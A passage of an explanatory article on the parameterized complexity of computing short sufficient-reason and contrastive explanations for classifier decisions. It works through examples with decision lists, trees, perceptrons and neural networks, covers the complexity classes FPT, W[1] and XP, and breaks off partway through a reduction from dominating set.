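# Parameterized complexity of finding concise explanations for classifier decisions

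## What an explanation is, and what it means for a problem to be tractable in a parameter

The parameterized complexity of classifier explanations concerns how much computing it takes to find a short explanation for one decision of a machine-learning model, and under what conditions the search stays feasible. When a bank's model turns down a loan, the applicant may ask which facts in the application determined the decision, or what would have to be different for the loan to be approved. Both questions have exact mathematical versions, and for most kinds of model the shortest answer is hard to compute in the worst case. The same problem may still take only seconds whenever the explanation is short or the model has few rules. Parameterized complexity is the branch of complexity theory that studies such cases.

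In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing classes of models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their decisions. They wanted a formal counterpart to the common belief that linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. For example, if a journal lets a program accept or reject papers, a rejected author might learn that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough, or that the program rejects every paper with more than 10 pages and type smaller than 11 points. They did not claim that computational complexity is the right notion of interpretability, only that it agrees with what people tend to believe. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to decision trees, rule sets and rule lists, focusing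 on parameterized complexity.

### Explaining one decision

A *classifier* is a function f that assigns a class to every input x. Each input has n features. In the standard setting, each feature is 0 or 1, and so is the class. Ordyniak and colleagues note that their hardness results carry over to any number of classes, as do their algorithms for single models. They leave open whether their algorithms for *ensembles*, which are several models that vote, also carry over.

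Their running example is a *decision list*, an ordered series of if-then rules with a default at the end:

- if x = 1 and y = 1 then 0;
- else if x = 0 and z = 0 then 1;
- else if y = 0 and z = 1 then 0;
- else 1.

Here x, y and z are three features, and the input to explain, e, has x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1. The first rule whose condition holds determines the class. For e, that is the rule for y = 0 and z = 1, so e belongs to class 0. Three features give only eight inputs, so it is easy to check them all.

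| x | y | z | Condition that applies | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | x = 0 and z = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 (this is e) | y = 0 and z = 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | x = 0 and z = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | default | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | default | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | y = 0 and z = 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | x = 1 and y = 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | x = 1 and y = 1 | 0 |

A *sufficient reason* for a decision is a set of features whose values in the input force the class, whatever values the other features take. Many papers call it an *abductive explanation*. The set {y, z} is a sufficient reason for e, because the only inputs with y = 0 and z = 1 are 001 and 101, and both are in class 0. Changing z alone turns e into 000, which is in class 1, so every sufficient reason for e must contain z. Changing y alone gives 011, also in class 1, so every sufficient reason must contain y too. The full set {x, y, z} is also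 sufficient, as the full set always is, but x is unnecessary.

The two changes in that argument are also explanations. A *contrastive explanation* is a set of input features whose values can be changed so that the class changes. For e, {y} and {z} are contrastive explanations, but {x} is not, because changing x gives 101, which is still in class 0.

An explanation is *subset-minimal* if removing any feature leaves a set that is no longer an explanation, and *minimum* if no explanation of its kind has fewer features. For e, both definitions give {y, z}, but they can differ. Suppose a classifier with features a, b and c outputs 1 when a = 1 or when b and c are both 1, and all three are 1 in the input. Then {a} is a minimum sufficient reason, while {b, c} is subset-minimal but not minimum, because it has two features.

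The *checking problem* is to decide whether a given set S of features is a sufficient reason. This is separate from finding a good set, and it can be hard by itself. The n − |S| features outside S are free, and the obvious method is to run the classifier on all 2^(n−|S|) ways of filling them in, which meant two inputs for {y, z}.

Two variants of these definitions are common. Ordyniak and colleagues also study *global* explanations, which do not start from an input. A global abductive explanation for a class is a partial assignment of values that forces that class, such as x = 1 and y = 1 for class 0 in the list above. A global contrastive explanation is a partial assignment that rules the class out, such as x = 0 and z = 0. The other variant relaxes the requirement that an explanation force the class, so that the class only has to stay the same with a stated probability when the remaining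 features are random.

### NP, coNP and the level above

Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the problem's description, which here consists of the model, the input to explain and a number k that limits the explanation's size. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning time at most a fixed power of that length. Ordyniak and colleagues define the size of a decision list as Σ(|t| + 1), summed over its rules, where |t| is the number of conditions in a rule. The example has size 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 10.

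*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For any classifier that runs in polynomial time, deciding whether an input has a contrastive explanation with at most k features is in NP. For e and k = 1, the input 011 proves a yes, and we can check it by counting its differences from e and running the classifier. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Someone who names 300 users can prove the claim by checking 44,850 pairs, but finding them can be much harder. Graph theorists call such a group a *clique*. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges.

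The checking problem is in *coNP*, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. For example, {x, y} is not a sufficient reason for e, because the input 000 agrees with e on x and y but has class 1. A "yes" answer has no obvious short proof, because it is a claim about every way of filling in the free features.

Finding a sufficient reason of at most k features combines both difficulties, because it asks whether *there is* a small set of features such that *all* inputs that agree with x on it get the same class. Problems of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, Σ₂ᵖ. Barceló and colleagues describe this class as the problems solvable in NP with an oracle that instantly answers NP questions. They proved that, for neural networks, finding a smallest sufficient reason is as hard as any problem in the class.

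A *reduction* turns each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Hardness and completeness are defined the same way for coNP and Σ₂ᵖ.

A small limit k on explanation size reduces the number of candidate explanations, but it doesn't make it faster to check by brute force whether a candidate is a sufficient reason. Suppose a model has 50 features and the applicant wants an explanation of at most five. There are about 2.4 million ways to flip between one and five features, so a computer can find a smallest contrastive explanation by running the model on each of them. There are about as many candidate sets for a sufficient reason, but a candidate with five features leaves 45 free, and checking it by brute force takes 2^45 runs, about 35 trillion.

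### When one quantity stays small

A *parameter* is a number k attached to each instance, such as the size of the explanation or the number of rules in the model. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable*, or in *FPT*, if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·N^c, where N is the length of the instance, c is a constant, and f is any computable function (not the classifier). The function f may grow very fast, but the exponent of N does not depend on k. A problem is in *XP* if an algorithm solves it in time N^f(k), which is polynomial for each fixed k, though the degree can grow with k.

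The textbook contrast is between two graph problems, vertex cover and clique. A *vertex cover* is a set of vertices that touches every edge. To look for one with at most k vertices, an algorithm can pick any uncovered edge and try adding each of its two ends, since at least one must be in the cover. It repeats this from each choice until it has added k vertices, so it explores at most 2^k branches and does a polynomial amount of work in each. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, compares this with the search for a clique of k vertices, where the simple method goes through all sets of k vertices and takes time n^O(k) on a graph with n vertices. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, vertex cover needs at most 1,024 branches, while the clique search has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets to go through. Both problems are NP-complete, so classical complexity theory does not distinguish them.

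*W[1]* contains every parameterized problem that reduces to clique, parameterized by the clique's size, under the kind of reduction that the next part defines. A *W[1]-hard* problem is at least as hard as clique, and theorists believe that no such problem is in FPT. *W[2]* is defined the same way from *dominating set*, which asks for k vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour among them. Dominating set seems harder than clique because checking a solution means finding a chosen neighbour for every other vertex, not just looking at pairs of chosen vertices.

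For some problems, the parameter does not help at all. A problem is *para-NP-hard* if it is already NP-hard for some constant value of the parameter, and such a problem is not even in XP unless P = NP. For example, colouring a map so that neighbouring countries differ is para-NP-hard in the number of colours, because it is NP-hard with three colours. *Para-coNP-hard* is defined the same way for coNP, and explanation problems supply a natural example. When k = 0, the question is whether the empty set is a sufficient reason, which means whether the model gives every input the same class. Ordyniak and colleagues call this the homogeneous model problem. Where it is coNP-hard, limiting the size of the sufficient reason does not make the search tractable.

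The classes nest: P ⊆ FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ XP ∩ para-NP. Theorists believe that each inclusion is strict.

### What a parameterized reduction must preserve

An ordinary reduction must preserve the answer and run in polynomial time. A *parameterized reduction* must also preserve the answer, but it may take time f(k)·N^c. In addition, the new parameter must be at most a computable function of the old parameter, regardless of the instance's size.

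The standard reduction from clique to vertex cover breaks that rule. It replaces a graph with its complement, which has the same vertices but joins two of them exactly when the original graph does not. A graph with n vertices has a clique of k vertices exactly when its complement has a vertex cover of n − k vertices. This is a valid ordinary reduction, but it changes the parameter from k to n − k. With 1,000 vertices and a clique of ten, the vertex cover algorithm has to search for a cover of 990 vertices, which can take up to 2^990 branches. The reduction therefore does not turn the fast algorithm for vertex cover into one for clique, as we would expect if the two problems really differ in difficulty.

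When a reduction from clique meets this requirement, an FPT algorithm for the target problem would give an FPT algorithm for clique. Such a reduction to an explanation problem is therefore evidence that the explanation problem is not in FPT.

### The assumptions behind hardness, as of December 2026

All of this evidence is conditional, because nobody has proved that clique is outside FPT or that NP-complete problems are outside P. Hardness results rest on one of three assumptions. The weakest is P ≠ NP. The next is FPT ≠ W[1], under which no algorithm finds cliques in time f(k)·n^c. The strongest is the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(cn), up to a polynomial factor, where 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a logical formula made of clauses with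 three variables each. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], which implies P ≠ NP. Neither converse is known, so a stronger assumption could be false while the weaker ones are true.

P ≠ NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he believes it and added, "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". He also pointed out that P ≠ NP could be true even if existing solvers work well on the problems people care about.

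ETH is false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes it, and Anthropic independently reported one the same month. For any fixed clause length, the algorithms count satisfying assignments in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n) (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*). The exponent is sublinear in n, but only slightly. OpenAI's proof came with a computer-checked version of a slightly weaker bound. By late November, Cook (2026) had reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

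None of this makes formulas easier to solve in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of Anthropic's type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

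The effect on theory is larger, because hundreds of papers derived lower bounds from ETH. One such bound is that, under ETH, no algorithm finds a clique of size k in time f(k)·n^o(k), where the exponent grows more slowly than k. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow stressed that such consequences are not false just because ETH is. The refutation removes one argument for them. Brunner and colleagues propose to rebuild many of the bounds on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. It rules out only algorithms that run in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) on formulas of length L, for some fixed ε > 0, and the new algorithms are not that fast. The rebuilt bounds are slightly weaker than the old ones.

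FPT ≠ W[1] survived the obvious attack, which is to write clique as a formula and run the new algorithms on it, because the formula ends up with too many variables. If the n vertices are numbered in binary, log₂ n true-or-false variables name one vertex, and k·log₂ n variables name k of them. Clauses then forbid any two chosen vertices without an edge between them. Each clause has about 2·log₂ n variables, but the new algorithms need clauses of fixed length. Splitting the clauses into pieces of three adds variables for each clause, and the number of clauses is polynomial in n. With that many variables, a subexponential algorithm is much slower than trying all sets of k vertices.

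The same encoding shows that a fast enough algorithm for clauses of any length would put clique in FPT. Suppose the algorithm runs in time 2^h(p) on p variables, up to a polynomial factor, and for each j, h(p) is at most p/j whenever p exceeds some cutoff computable from j. Put p = k·log₂ n and j = k. Above the cutoff, h(p) is at most log₂ n, so 2^h(p) is at most n. Below the cutoff, h(p) is at most some function of k. Together, these bounds put clique in FPT. Molter uses arguments of this kind in the other direction, to derive lower bounds that once relied on ETH from FPT ≠ W[1] alone.

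The refutation of ETH does affect M[1], a class inside W[1] that consists, roughly, of satisfiability problems with very few variables relative to the length of the input. Earlier work had shown that a version of ETH is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1], so the refutation collapses M[1] into FPT. This is a reason to be somewhat less confident in FPT ≠ W[1] than theorists were a year ago, though no one has found a way to extend the collapse to W[1]. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover and independent set, the search for k vertices with no edges between them, among the problems that gain subexponential algorithms from the refutation. Since the cliques of a graph are exactly the independent sets of its complement, clique also gains an algorithm that is subexponential in the number of vertices n. That does not put clique in FPT, because when k is small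 and n is large, a running time whose exponent is only slightly below n is far longer than the n^O(k) it takes to go through all sets of k vertices.

A second setback concerns clique itself. The best classical algorithm for finding a clique of size k lists the cliques of size k/3, of which there are at most n^(k/3), treats each as a single vertex of a new graph, and looks for a triangle there by matrix multiplication. If multiplying two m × m matrices takes time about m^ω, where ω is a constant between 2 and 2.38, the whole search takes about n^(ωk/3), which is faster than trying all sets of k vertices. The *fine-grained k-clique hypothesis* was that this exponent is the best possible. According to Ye (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, Vassilevska Williams and Zamir refuted it in 2026 with an algorithm that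 runs in time n^((ω−δ)k/3) for some constant δ > 0 and all sufficiently large k. In November, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted a related hypothesis about cliques in structures whose edges join three or more vertices.

W[1]-hardness does not depend on the value of that exponent. The new algorithm replaces ω with a slightly smaller constant, but doubling k still doubles the exponent. To put clique in FPT, an algorithm would need an exponent that does not grow with k. A weaker goal is an exponent that grows more slowly than k. Ye assumes this is impossible in order to rule out running times of the form f(k)·n^o(k). Neither 2026 result achieves it, and Vassilevska Williams and Zamir list whether it can be achieved as an open question.

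## Smallest explanations and explanations that cannot be shortened

Much of the difficulty in explaining a decision comes from asking for the smallest explanation. Finding a subset-minimal explanation is easier, and a simple procedure does this for every model whose candidate explanations we can check.

### The deletion algorithm

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, give the procedure for any model that a constraint solver can handle. For a classifier f and an input x with n features, it runs as follows:

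1. Start with S as the set of all n features.
2. Go through the features once, in any order. For each feature i, check whether S without i still forces the class f(x).
3. If it does, remove i from S. If it does not, keep i.
4. After the last feature, return S.

The decision list from the previous section assigns class 0 to the input e, where x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1. The algorithm first drops x, because the values of y and z still force class 0. It then keeps both y and z, because changing either one alone reverses the decision. After three checks, it returns {y, z}.

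It may seem that one pass is not enough, because a feature that the algorithm kept early on could become unnecessary after later deletions. This cannot happen, because any superset of a sufficient reason is also sufficient: fixing more features only leaves fewer inputs that could have the wrong class. Suppose the algorithm kept feature i when the current set was S, because S without i was not sufficient. The final set A is a subset of S, so A without i is a subset of S without i. If A without i were sufficient, S without i would be too, and it was not. (The argument fails for explanations that only have to hold with a stated probability, since fixing one more feature can lower that probability.)

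The algorithm solves the checking problem n times. Ordyniak and colleagues use it on decision trees, where each check takes polynomial time, so the whole search does too. For a neural network, each check may be hard, but the algorithm still needs only n of them.

The explanation the algorithm finds depends on the order in which it deletes features. Let f = x₁ OR (x₂ AND … AND xₙ), which extends the earlier example with a, b and c to n features, and let all of them be 1 in the input, so that the class is 1. Both {x₁} and {x₂, …, xₙ} are subset-minimal. If the algorithm tries x₁ first, it deletes x₁ because the other features still force class 1. It then can't delete any of the others, so the explanation has n − 1 features. If it starts with any other feature, it deletes that feature because x₁ still forces the class. The AND can then no longer force class 1, so the algorithm must keep x₁ and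 deletes all the rest. With 100 features, it returns either one feature or 99. A random order gives the long explanation with probability only 1/n here, but long explanations are more likely for some other models.

### Sufficient reasons as hitting sets

Contrastive explanations help in finding the smallest sufficient reason. A *hitting set* for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. The sufficient reasons for a decision are exactly the hitting sets of its contrastive explanations. If a set S of features shares none with some contrastive explanation C, then changing some features in C changes the class while those in S stay fixed, so S is not a sufficient reason. Conversely, if S is not a sufficient reason, some input agrees with x on S but has another class. The features on which that input differs from x form a contrastive explanation that shares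 no feature with S.

A minimum sufficient reason is therefore a minimum hitting set of the subset-minimal contrastive explanations. For e, these explanations are {y} and {z}, and the smallest set that hits both is {y, z}. For f, changing the class means setting x₁ and at least one other feature to 0, so the subset-minimal contrastive explanations are the pairs {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃}, up to {x₁, xₙ}. Drawn as edges, these pairs form a star with x₁ at its centre, and a hitting set is a vertex cover of the star. The minimal vertex covers are {x₁} and the set of all n − 1 outer vertices. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) contains a three-rule list with the same pattern, whose sufficient reasons are {1, 2} and {3} and whose contrastive explanations are {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

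Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this duality for subset-minimal explanations in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, building on Reiter's 1980s work on fault diagnosis. It also holds in reverse, so the subset-minimal contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the subset-minimal sufficient reasons. It follows, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states, that a feature belongs to some subset-minimal sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some subset-minimal contrastive explanation. In the running example, x belongs to no explanation of either kind.

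There may be exponentially many contrastive explanations, so listing them all first is often hopeless. The 2018 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues gives an algorithm that collects them only as it needs them. For e it could run like this:

- The collection is empty, so its smallest hitting set is the empty set. That does not force class 0, because the input 010 is in class 1. This input differs from e on y and z, so {y, z} joins the collection.
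- A smallest hitting set is now {y}. It fails on 000, which differs from e only on z, so {z} joins.
- The smallest hitting set is now {z}. It fails on 011, which differs from e only on y, so {y} joins.
- The smallest hitting set is now {y, z}, which is a sufficient reason, so the algorithm stops.

The answer is a minimum because every sufficient reason must hit every set in the collection, and no set smaller than the answer does. In the worst case the number of rounds is exponential, and each round includes an NP-hard hitting-set problem. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), modern optimisation solvers can handle that problem in practice, and this method is often faster than searching directly for a minimum explanation.

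The two kinds of explanation can also be combined. A contrastive explanation shows that some change reverses the decision, but not which other features must stay fixed. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, identify those features by finding a sufficient reason for the changed input. For example, changing z in e gives 000, which is in class 1 and has {x, z} as a sufficient reason. So changing z to 0 and keeping x at 0 guarantees class 1 for any value of y.

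### Trees, perceptrons and neural networks

Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard these problems are for three kinds of model. A *decision tree* tests one feature at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. A *perceptron* adds up the weights of the features that are 1, adds a constant b, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0. A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) is a neural network that passes the features through one or more hidden layers of such sums, where each neuron outputs its total, or 0 if the total is negative.

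| Problem | Decision trees | Perceptrons | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Minimum contrastive explanation | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Smallest explanations are easy to find for perceptrons because each feature affects the total independently. Suppose the class is 1. In the worst case, a free feature with weight w adds min(0, w) to the total. Fixing the feature at its value in x raises this worst case by |w| if the value is 1 and w is positive, or if the value is 0 and w is negative, and by nothing otherwise. These increases add up, so the best k features to fix are the k with the largest increases. The algorithm fixes features from largest increase to smallest until the worst-case total reaches 0.

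The function f from the deletion example is a perceptron with weight n − 1 on x₁, weight 1 on every other feature, and b = −(n − 1). With all features free, the worst total is −(n − 1), and fixing x₁ raises it to 0. Sorting therefore finds {x₁} immediately, while deletion in a bad order returns n − 1 features. Deletion also finds a smallest explanation if it tries to remove the features with the smallest push first. The same sorted list solves the contrastive problem, because changing the features with the largest pushes reverses the decision in the fewest changes.

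For a decision tree, we can easily check a set S by removing every branch that contradicts the fixed features and seeing whether the remaining leaves all have the same class. Contrastive explanations are also easy to find, because each leaf of the opposite class gives one, consisting of the features on its path where x disagrees. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, proved that if we discard every such set that contains another, the remaining sets are exactly the subset-minimal contrastive explanations. There are at most as many of these as there are leaves. A minimum sufficient reason is a minimum hitting set for them, and finding that hitting set is the hard step.

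Barceló and colleagues proved the hardness with a reduction from dominating set. They start from a directed acyclic graph whose vertices are ordered so that every edge leads from an earlier vertex to a later one. The decision tree has one feature per vertex, and all features are 1 in the input being explained. The tree tests the vertices from last to first and outputs 1 if they are all 1. If it reaches a vertex that is 0, it instead tests the vertices with an edge into that one, and outputs 1 if any of them is 1 and 0 otherwise.

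The classifier thus outputs class 0 exactly when some vertex and all the vertices that point to it are set to 0. A set of fixed features prevents this exactly when it is a dominating set, meaning that for every vertex it contains that vertex or one that points to it. Sorting doesn't help here, because the value of fixing one vertex depends on which others are already fixed.

MLPs are harder because they can simulate any logical circuit. A neuron that computes 1 − a acts as NOT, and one that adds m inputs and subtracts m − 1 acts as AND. Deciding whether the empty set is a sufficient reason is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is always true, which is coNP-complete. For contrastive explanations, Barceló and colleagues build a network that outputs 1 when the features set to 1 form a vertex cover of a graph. The smallest set of features that must change to reverse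 the decision on the all-0 input is then a smallest vertex cover.

The proof for minimum sufficient reasons starts from a problem that Umans had shown to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Given a formula that is an OR of several ANDs, the problem is to decide whether at most k of the conditions in the last AND are enough to make the whole formula true. A sufficient reason may also use variables that don't occur in the last AND, so Barceló and colleagues make k + 1 copies of the formula, each with its own copies of those outside variables, and require all the copies to be true. A sufficient reason with at most k features cannot include outside variables from every copy, so in at least one copy the conditions from the last AND must be enough on their own.

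### What a subset-minimal explanation loses

For trees, finding a smallest explanation is NP-hard, but a subset-minimal one can be found in polynomial time. For MLPs, finding a smallest explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while finding a subset-minimal one takes n checks, each in coNP. For perceptrons, even a smallest explanation can be found in polynomial time. A subset-minimal explanation can be longer than a smallest one, by a factor of n − 1 in the case of f, and for some models it is hard even to approximate the minimum size.

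Ignatiev and colleagues concluded in 2018 that subset-minimal explanations are usually a better choice than minimum ones, even though they are longer. They trained neural networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features, and gave each method 30 minutes to explain every sample in a dataset. Deletion, which finds subset-minimal explanations, finished on all 12 datasets, but the search for minimum explanations finished on only nine. On those nine, the subset-minimal explanations were on average between 2% and 32% longer. For the hepatitis dataset, they had 11.42 features on average instead of 9.39, and took 0.06 seconds each instead of 2.89. On images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, deletion took about 53 seconds per image, while the search for a minimum found nothing within an hour.

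Decision trees give similar results. Audemard and colleagues compared explanations found by deleting features from the input's path through the tree with the smallest explanations, found by exact search. The median size was the same in 11 of the 12 datasets they report in detail and differed by one feature in the other.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, that subset-minimal explanations can be much larger and less informative than the smallest ones. They studied networks that add up the outputs of small separate networks, one per feature. As with a perceptron, each feature has its own worst-case effect, so they sort the features by it. A binary search of the sorted list then finds a smallest explanation with about log₂ n checks of the full model, where n is the number of features. Features outside the explanation can vary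 only within a small distance of their original values.

| Dataset | Minimum | Deletion in the order of the features | Deletion, least sensitive features first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.00 | 16.58 | 16.27 |
| Credit | 3.76 | 12.42 | 3.82 |
| FICO HELOC | 5.59 | 15.60 | 9.45 |

These are average numbers of features. Finding the minimum explanation was also faster on Breast Cancer, taking 36 seconds against 635 for plain deletion, but on FICO HELOC it took about twice as long as plain deletion.

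The two sets of experiments are consistent. In the 2018 networks, the explanations already contained about 60% of the features on average, which limited the size of the gap. In an additive model, many small contributions can replace a few large ones, as x₂ to xₙ replace x₁ in f. The Credit results show that a good feature order can remove nearly all of the loss. The argument for accepting subset-minimal explanations is therefore strongest where exact search is infeasible, and weak for models whose features we can sort.

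The order of deletion affects the content of an explanation as well as its length. When Ignatiev and colleagues deleted pixels from the top left to the bottom right, the explanations of the digits 1 and 3 consisted mostly of pixels at the bottom of the image. These explanations were correct but gave a person little idea of why the network saw that digit. Deleting the pixels farthest from the centre first gave different explanations, and Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that users could choose an order to suit their preferences.

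Even a minimum explanation leaves out a lot when there are many alternatives. Audemard and colleagues found that a single decision tree's classification of one digit image had 482,185,073,664 subset-minimal sufficient reasons, some very different from each other. They argue that one reason is not informative enough in such cases, and propose also reporting the *necessary* features, which are in every sufficient reason, and the *relevant* ones, which are in at least one subset-minimal reason. Both can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees. By the duality, a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone reverses the decision. In their tree for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, a typical decision had 6 necessary features and 60 relevant ones.

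## Explanation size as the parameter

People who ask for an explanation usually want a short one, so a natural parameter is k, the maximum number of features the explanation may contain. Barceló and colleagues argue that sufficient reasons with fewer features tell us more about the decision. With n binary features, a reason of size k determines the class of 2^(n−k) inputs, so a reason with one fewer feature covers twice as many. For contrastive explanations, *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) justifies seeking the smallest one on the grounds that it is the least change that alters the prediction. A small k makes contrastive explanations much easier to compute, but helps far less with sufficient reasons.

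### Flipping every small set of features

Ordyniak and colleagues describe a simple search for a smallest contrastive explanation, which works for any model that runs in polynomial time. In order of size, it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the input x to get its class.
2. For each size from 1 to k, go through all sets of that many features. For each set, flip all its features in x and run the model on the result.
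3. Stop at the first set that changes the class, and return it. If no set does, x has no contrastive explanation with at most k features.

A contrastive explanation may include features that do not need to change to reverse the decision. The search can still test each set by flipping all its features, because if flipping only some of them reversed the decision, those features would form a smaller explanation, which the search would already have found.

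In the worst case, the number of runs is the number of non-empty sets with at most k features:

| Features n | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 1.7 × 10⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁷ |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 × 10⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 8.3 × 10¹² |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5.0 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 8.3 × 10¹⁷ |

At a million runs per second, 1,000 features and k = 3 take under three minutes, while k = 5 takes about 96 days. With 10,000 features, k = 5 takes about 26,000 years. Multiplying n by 10 multiplies the work by about 10^k, so this algorithm shows that the problem is in XP but not that it is in FPT. If each feature has d possible values instead of two, the search must try up to (d−1)^k combinations of new values for each set.

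The search uses only the model's outputs, so it also works for a model available only as an online service. No algorithm limited to these outputs can do much better. Suppose a model outputs 1 on a single input, which differs from x in exactly k features, and 0 everywhere else. The algorithm gets only 0s until it tries that input, so in the worst case it has to try all sets of k features. A faster algorithm has to use the model's structure. In a decision tree, for example, the leaves of the opposite class give all the candidates, so the problem is in P for any k.

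### Why a small k does not make sufficient reasons easy

Finding a sufficient reason of size k can be hard even at k = 0, where the task is to decide whether the model gives every input the same class. Ordyniak and colleagues show that this task, the homogeneous model problem, underlies most of their hardness results.

They prove that it is hard for a *decision set*, which is an unordered collection of if-then rules that all assign the same class, with the other class as the default. Consider three rules over the features p, q and r:

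- if p = 0 then 1;
- if p = 1 and q = 0 then 1;
- if q = 1 and r = 0 then 1;
- otherwise 0.

Seven of the eight inputs satisfy a rule, but p = q = r = 1 satisfies none, so the model is not constant. Adding the rule "if p = 1 and r = 1 then 1" would make it constant. In general, the rules of a decision set form an OR of ANDs, and the model always outputs 1 exactly when that formula is always true. Deciding whether such a formula is always true is coNP-hard, so it is coNP-hard to tell whether the empty set explains a decision, even with at most three conditions per rule. The same holds for neural networks, as the previous section showed. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is therefore para-coNP-hard in k for both kinds of model, and no algorithm solves it in time n^f(k) unless P = NP.

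The problem is just as hard for larger values of k as for k = 0, where the explanation has no features. Take any decision set whose rules all output 1, and add five new features z₁ to z₅ as conditions in every rule. Consider an input where the new features are all 1 and the old ones satisfy a rule. Setting any new feature to 0 switches off all the rules, so every sufficient reason must contain all five. A sufficient reason with at most five features therefore exists exactly when {z₁, …, z₅} is sufficient, which is true exactly when the original decision set always outputs 1. The same construction works for any constant in place of five.

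A guarantee that a sufficient reason with at most k features exists would not help much. It makes k = 0 trivial, since the answer is the empty set, but not k = 1. Take two DNF formulas ψ₁ and ψ₂, at least one of which is always true, and let the classifier be (z₁ AND ψ₁) OR (z₂ AND ψ₂), which is easy to write as a decision set. For an input with z₁ = z₂ = 1, {z₁} is a sufficient reason exactly when ψ₁ is always true, {z₂} is a sufficient reason exactly when ψ₂ is always true, and no other single feature is enough. Finding a one-feature explanation therefore means finding a formula that is always true. If an algorithm could do that in polynomial time, every problem in both NP and coNP would be in P, including the yes-or-no version of factoring whole numbers.

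A fixed k does simplify the problem in one respect. There are only about n^k candidate sets, so the algorithm can check each of them. If none is a sufficient reason, a list with one counterexample per candidate proves it, and for fixed k that list has polynomial length. For neural networks, this lowers the problem from Σ₂ᵖ to coNP. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) shows that without a fixed limit, finding a smallest sufficient explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for additive networks like those in the previous section if each small network may read several features together. This holds even if each one reads at most a constant number of features. Under standard assumptions, the problem therefore can't be solved with a polynomial number of calls to a network verifier, a program that can decide whether a given set is sufficient.

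Whether n^k checks are practical depends on how fast the verifier is. If each check takes a tenth of a second, a search with 50 features and k = 3 needs at most 20,875 checks, or about 35 minutes. With 1,000 features, it can take more than six months.

### A single decision tree

Finding a minimum sufficient reason for a decision tree's classification is in XP, because an algorithm can try every set of at most k features and check each one in polynomial time. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the problem is W[2]-hard by reducing from the problem of finding a hitting set of at most k elements. Dominating set is the special case in which each set to be hit consists of a vertex and its neighbours.

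An example of the reduction starts with the question of whether the path a–b–c–d has a dominating set of two vertices. Each vertex gives a set containing itself and its neighbors: {a, b} for a, {a, b, c} for b, {b, c, d} for c and {c, d} for d.

The classifier has one feature per vertex. It outputs 1 on exactly four inputs, one for each set. In each of these inputs, the features in the set are 1 and all others are 0. In the order a, b, c, d, the four inputs are 1100, 1110, 0111 and 0011. The input to explain is 0000, which has class 0.

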